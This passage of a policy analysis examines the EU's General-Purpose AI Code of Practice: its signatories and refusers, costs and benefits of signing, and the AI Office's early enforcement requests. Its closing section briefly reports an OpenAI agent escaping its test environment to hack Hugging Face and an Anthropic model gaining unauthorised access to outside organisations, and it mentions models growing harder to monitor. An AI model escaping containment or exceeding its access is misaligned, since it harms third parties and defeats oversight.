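De Champris was nevertheless disappointed that "so much effort and political grandstanding" had produced so few results. The association complained about other parts of the Act, where negotiators had kept a requirement to register certain systems that were not high-risk and had rejected a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content. The labelling rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and CCIA Europe expected the AI Office to finish the accompanying code and guidelines only around then.

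## Who signed, who refused, and are signatories worse off?

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for GPAI models began to apply. It had 26 names, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller companies. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had already refused to sign. TechInformed pointed out that no Chinese companies were on the list.

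The European Commission's list has changed since then:

| Date of list | Names | Joined since the previous list | Gone since the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| August and September 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |

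The totals leave out xAI, which the Commission lists separately and had still signed only one chapter in September 2026. The Commission does not explain why the other names disappeared, so it is unclear whether those companies withdrew. All seven large developers on the first list were still listed.

The lists may also be incomplete, because the European Commission publishes only the names of signatories that agree to be named. Apple, DeepSeek and Alibaba are on none of the lists, which suggests but does not prove that they did not sign.

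CCIA Europe's members therefore split. Amazon and Google signed, Meta refused, and Apple either stayed out or did not want its name published.

### Why companies signed or refused

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its Chief Global Affairs Officer, said that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also expected the Code to hold back advanced AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it. CCIA Europe had made the same two complaints but named particular measures, which Kaplan did not do in the remarks Kroet quotes.

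xAI accused the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported, and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. It accepted the chapter with the external evaluations, which de Champris had used as his example of an overly prescriptive measure. So the company shared his view of the copyright chapter, but it was willing to take on the most demanding part of the Code.

Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said the final Code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the initial version had. But it still worried that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. It was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. De Champris's July statement had not mentioned trade secrets, so Google was raising a complaint that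 its own association had dropped.

Microsoft signed to build trust in its models, but its vice-president for European government affairs, Nanna-Louize Linde, said the Act "would benefit from simplification". Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, according to Kroet and Hess in *Meta won’t sign EU’s AI Code, but who will?*

These decisions are some evidence against de Champris's claim that signatories are worse off. Google and Amazon signed although the law didn't require it, and they have enough lawyers to compare the options. But they may have thought the Code excessive and signed anyway because staying out looked worse. The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* reported that, after Meta's refusal, a Commission spokesperson warned that companies choosing another way to comply "risk facing increased regulatory scrutiny". According to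 Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### Does signing cost more?

CCIA Europe's statement does not explain why signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". The argument is probably something like this:

1. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act bind every provider, whether or not it signs the Code.
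2. A signatory also promises to take particular measures, some of which the Act does not mention.
3. A non-signatory can meet the same legal duties in any adequate way, including a cheaper one.
4. So signing can add costs, and a company that stays out avoids them.

The law binds everyone, and signatories promise extra detail, but a non-signatory saves money only if the AI Office accepts its cheaper method without much argument.

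A company could probably save the most by testing its model only internally instead of paying independent evaluators. But if it cannot persuade the AI Office that its own testing is enough, it may have to pay for outside testing anyway, as well as for the dispute.

For cheaper measures, such as a contact point for rightsholders, justifying an alternative could easily cost more than the alternative saves, especially since non-signatories may have to study the Code anyway for their gap analysis.

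Gry Hasselbalch, a scholar of data and AI ethics, told Kroet and Hess that signing was "just a formality" for this reason. That goes too far, because signing gives the Commission a list of specific promises to check. But the Code still matters to companies that don't sign, and lawyers at William Fry also saw a problem for them, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

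Signing also requires much more of some companies than of others. The Safety and Security chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan to develop a model with systemic risk. The cost of external evaluators therefore falls mainly on the few companies with the most advanced models, several of which are CCIA Europe's members or their direct competitors.

De Champris is most likely to be right about a company that is confident in its own compliance methods and can defend them to the AI Office with little effort. He is less likely to be right about a small company without a legal department, because a ready-made list of measures may save such a company more work than it adds.

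### What signatories get in return

The main benefit of signing is knowing in advance what the Commission will check. The Commission also promised a lighter administrative burden, but neither it nor CCIA Europe has published an estimate of how much work signing adds or saves.

The European Commission promised that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would assume good faith during the first year and would not reproach them for violating the Act. The Commission gave cybersecurity as an example of a commitment that might take time. This promise was less valuable than it sounds because the Commission could not fine anyone before August 2026. But the AI Office also offered to work closely with signatories so that they could keep releasing models in the EU without delays, which may have been more useful to a company planning a launch.

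Signing could also reduce a fine. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, but the Act does not set a discount, and no fine has yet been imposed from which to estimate one.

Signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Most have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members can regularly ask the AI Office what it expects.

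CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the meeting on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The AI Office explained how companies could assess a released model's risks using data on what people do with it. It also covered the information about web crawlers that signatories must make available to rightsholders.

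The discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses shows why a company might want to attend the meetings. These clauses reserve a developer's right to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A company that heard this in July could revise its safety framework before the Commission was able to fine it. Outsiders can read summaries of the meetings but can't ask questions or argue for a different interpretation.

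None of this means signatories are presumed to comply with the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out. Taylor Wessing (2025) also warned that the Code is "not a 'safe harbour'".

The Commission can easily fault a signatory for missing one of the Code's deadlines, but meeting them all doesn't guarantee that the company will be found compliant. De Champris's argument would have been stronger if he had pointed out this weakness in the Commission's offer, because it doesn't depend on whether any particular measure is excessive. A presumption of compliance would give companies a much clearer reason to accept the extra detail.

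### The first information requests

Since August 2026, some evidence has emerged of how the Commission treats signatories and non-signatories. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. He describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative.

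He says the requests show that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether the rules apply to them, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code or complied "with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

If Mätzler is right, the AI Office uses the Code as a benchmark for everyone. Non-signatories could still argue that a particular measure is unnecessary, but they would have to do so measure by measure, so staying out is less likely to save them much. Using the Code this way also strengthens de Champris's complaint about scope, since measures the Act does not spell out could affect companies that never agreed to them.

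Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. There were two sets:

- Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security and safety practices. The questions covered how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.
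- More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission picked companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its earlier informal questions on copyright.

At least nine of the companies in the copyright group were not on the Commission's public list, which then had 21 full signatories and xAI. So the AI Office contacted companies outside the Code. But it chose them because of missing summaries or unanswered questions, and the duty to publish a summary is the same for everyone.

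On safety, Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Signing may have helped, since the Taskforce is one way to stay in contact, but she did not say so, and a non-signatory could also talk to the Commission regularly.

The two groups are harder to compare because the Commission has not named the companies it wrote to. It does not publish the list because the letters are only requests for information, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. Despite the spokesperson's warning in July 2025, there is no public sign that the Commission has treated Meta more harshly than the signatories, or that Meta has had an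 easier time.

The AI Office can also learn about companies without asking them. Mätzler reports that the office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. These channels could make it harder for a non-signatory to avoid attention by saying little.

Some campaigners still doubt that the AI Office can check compliance well enough. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. The groups said the most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves. If so, a signatory that keeps expensive promises could be worse off than a competitor that only claims to have done the equivalent. That would be the kind of disadvantage de Champris described, but better checks would fix it without changing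 the Code.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under the most visible pressure, both signed the code. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson said it was time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases.

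dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October. The AI Office had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

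So signing did not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from scrutiny, but it probably didn't cause the scrutiny either, because the Commission was responding to serious and well-publicised incidents. A proper test of de Champris's claim would look at how the Commission handles a similar incident at a company that has not signed, but no such case has come up publicly.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly.

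If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to decide how much weight to give the Code. It could use the companies' detailed commitments as evidence against them, or count their efforts to follow the Code in their favour when setting a fine. A spokesperson says the Commission has so far only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.
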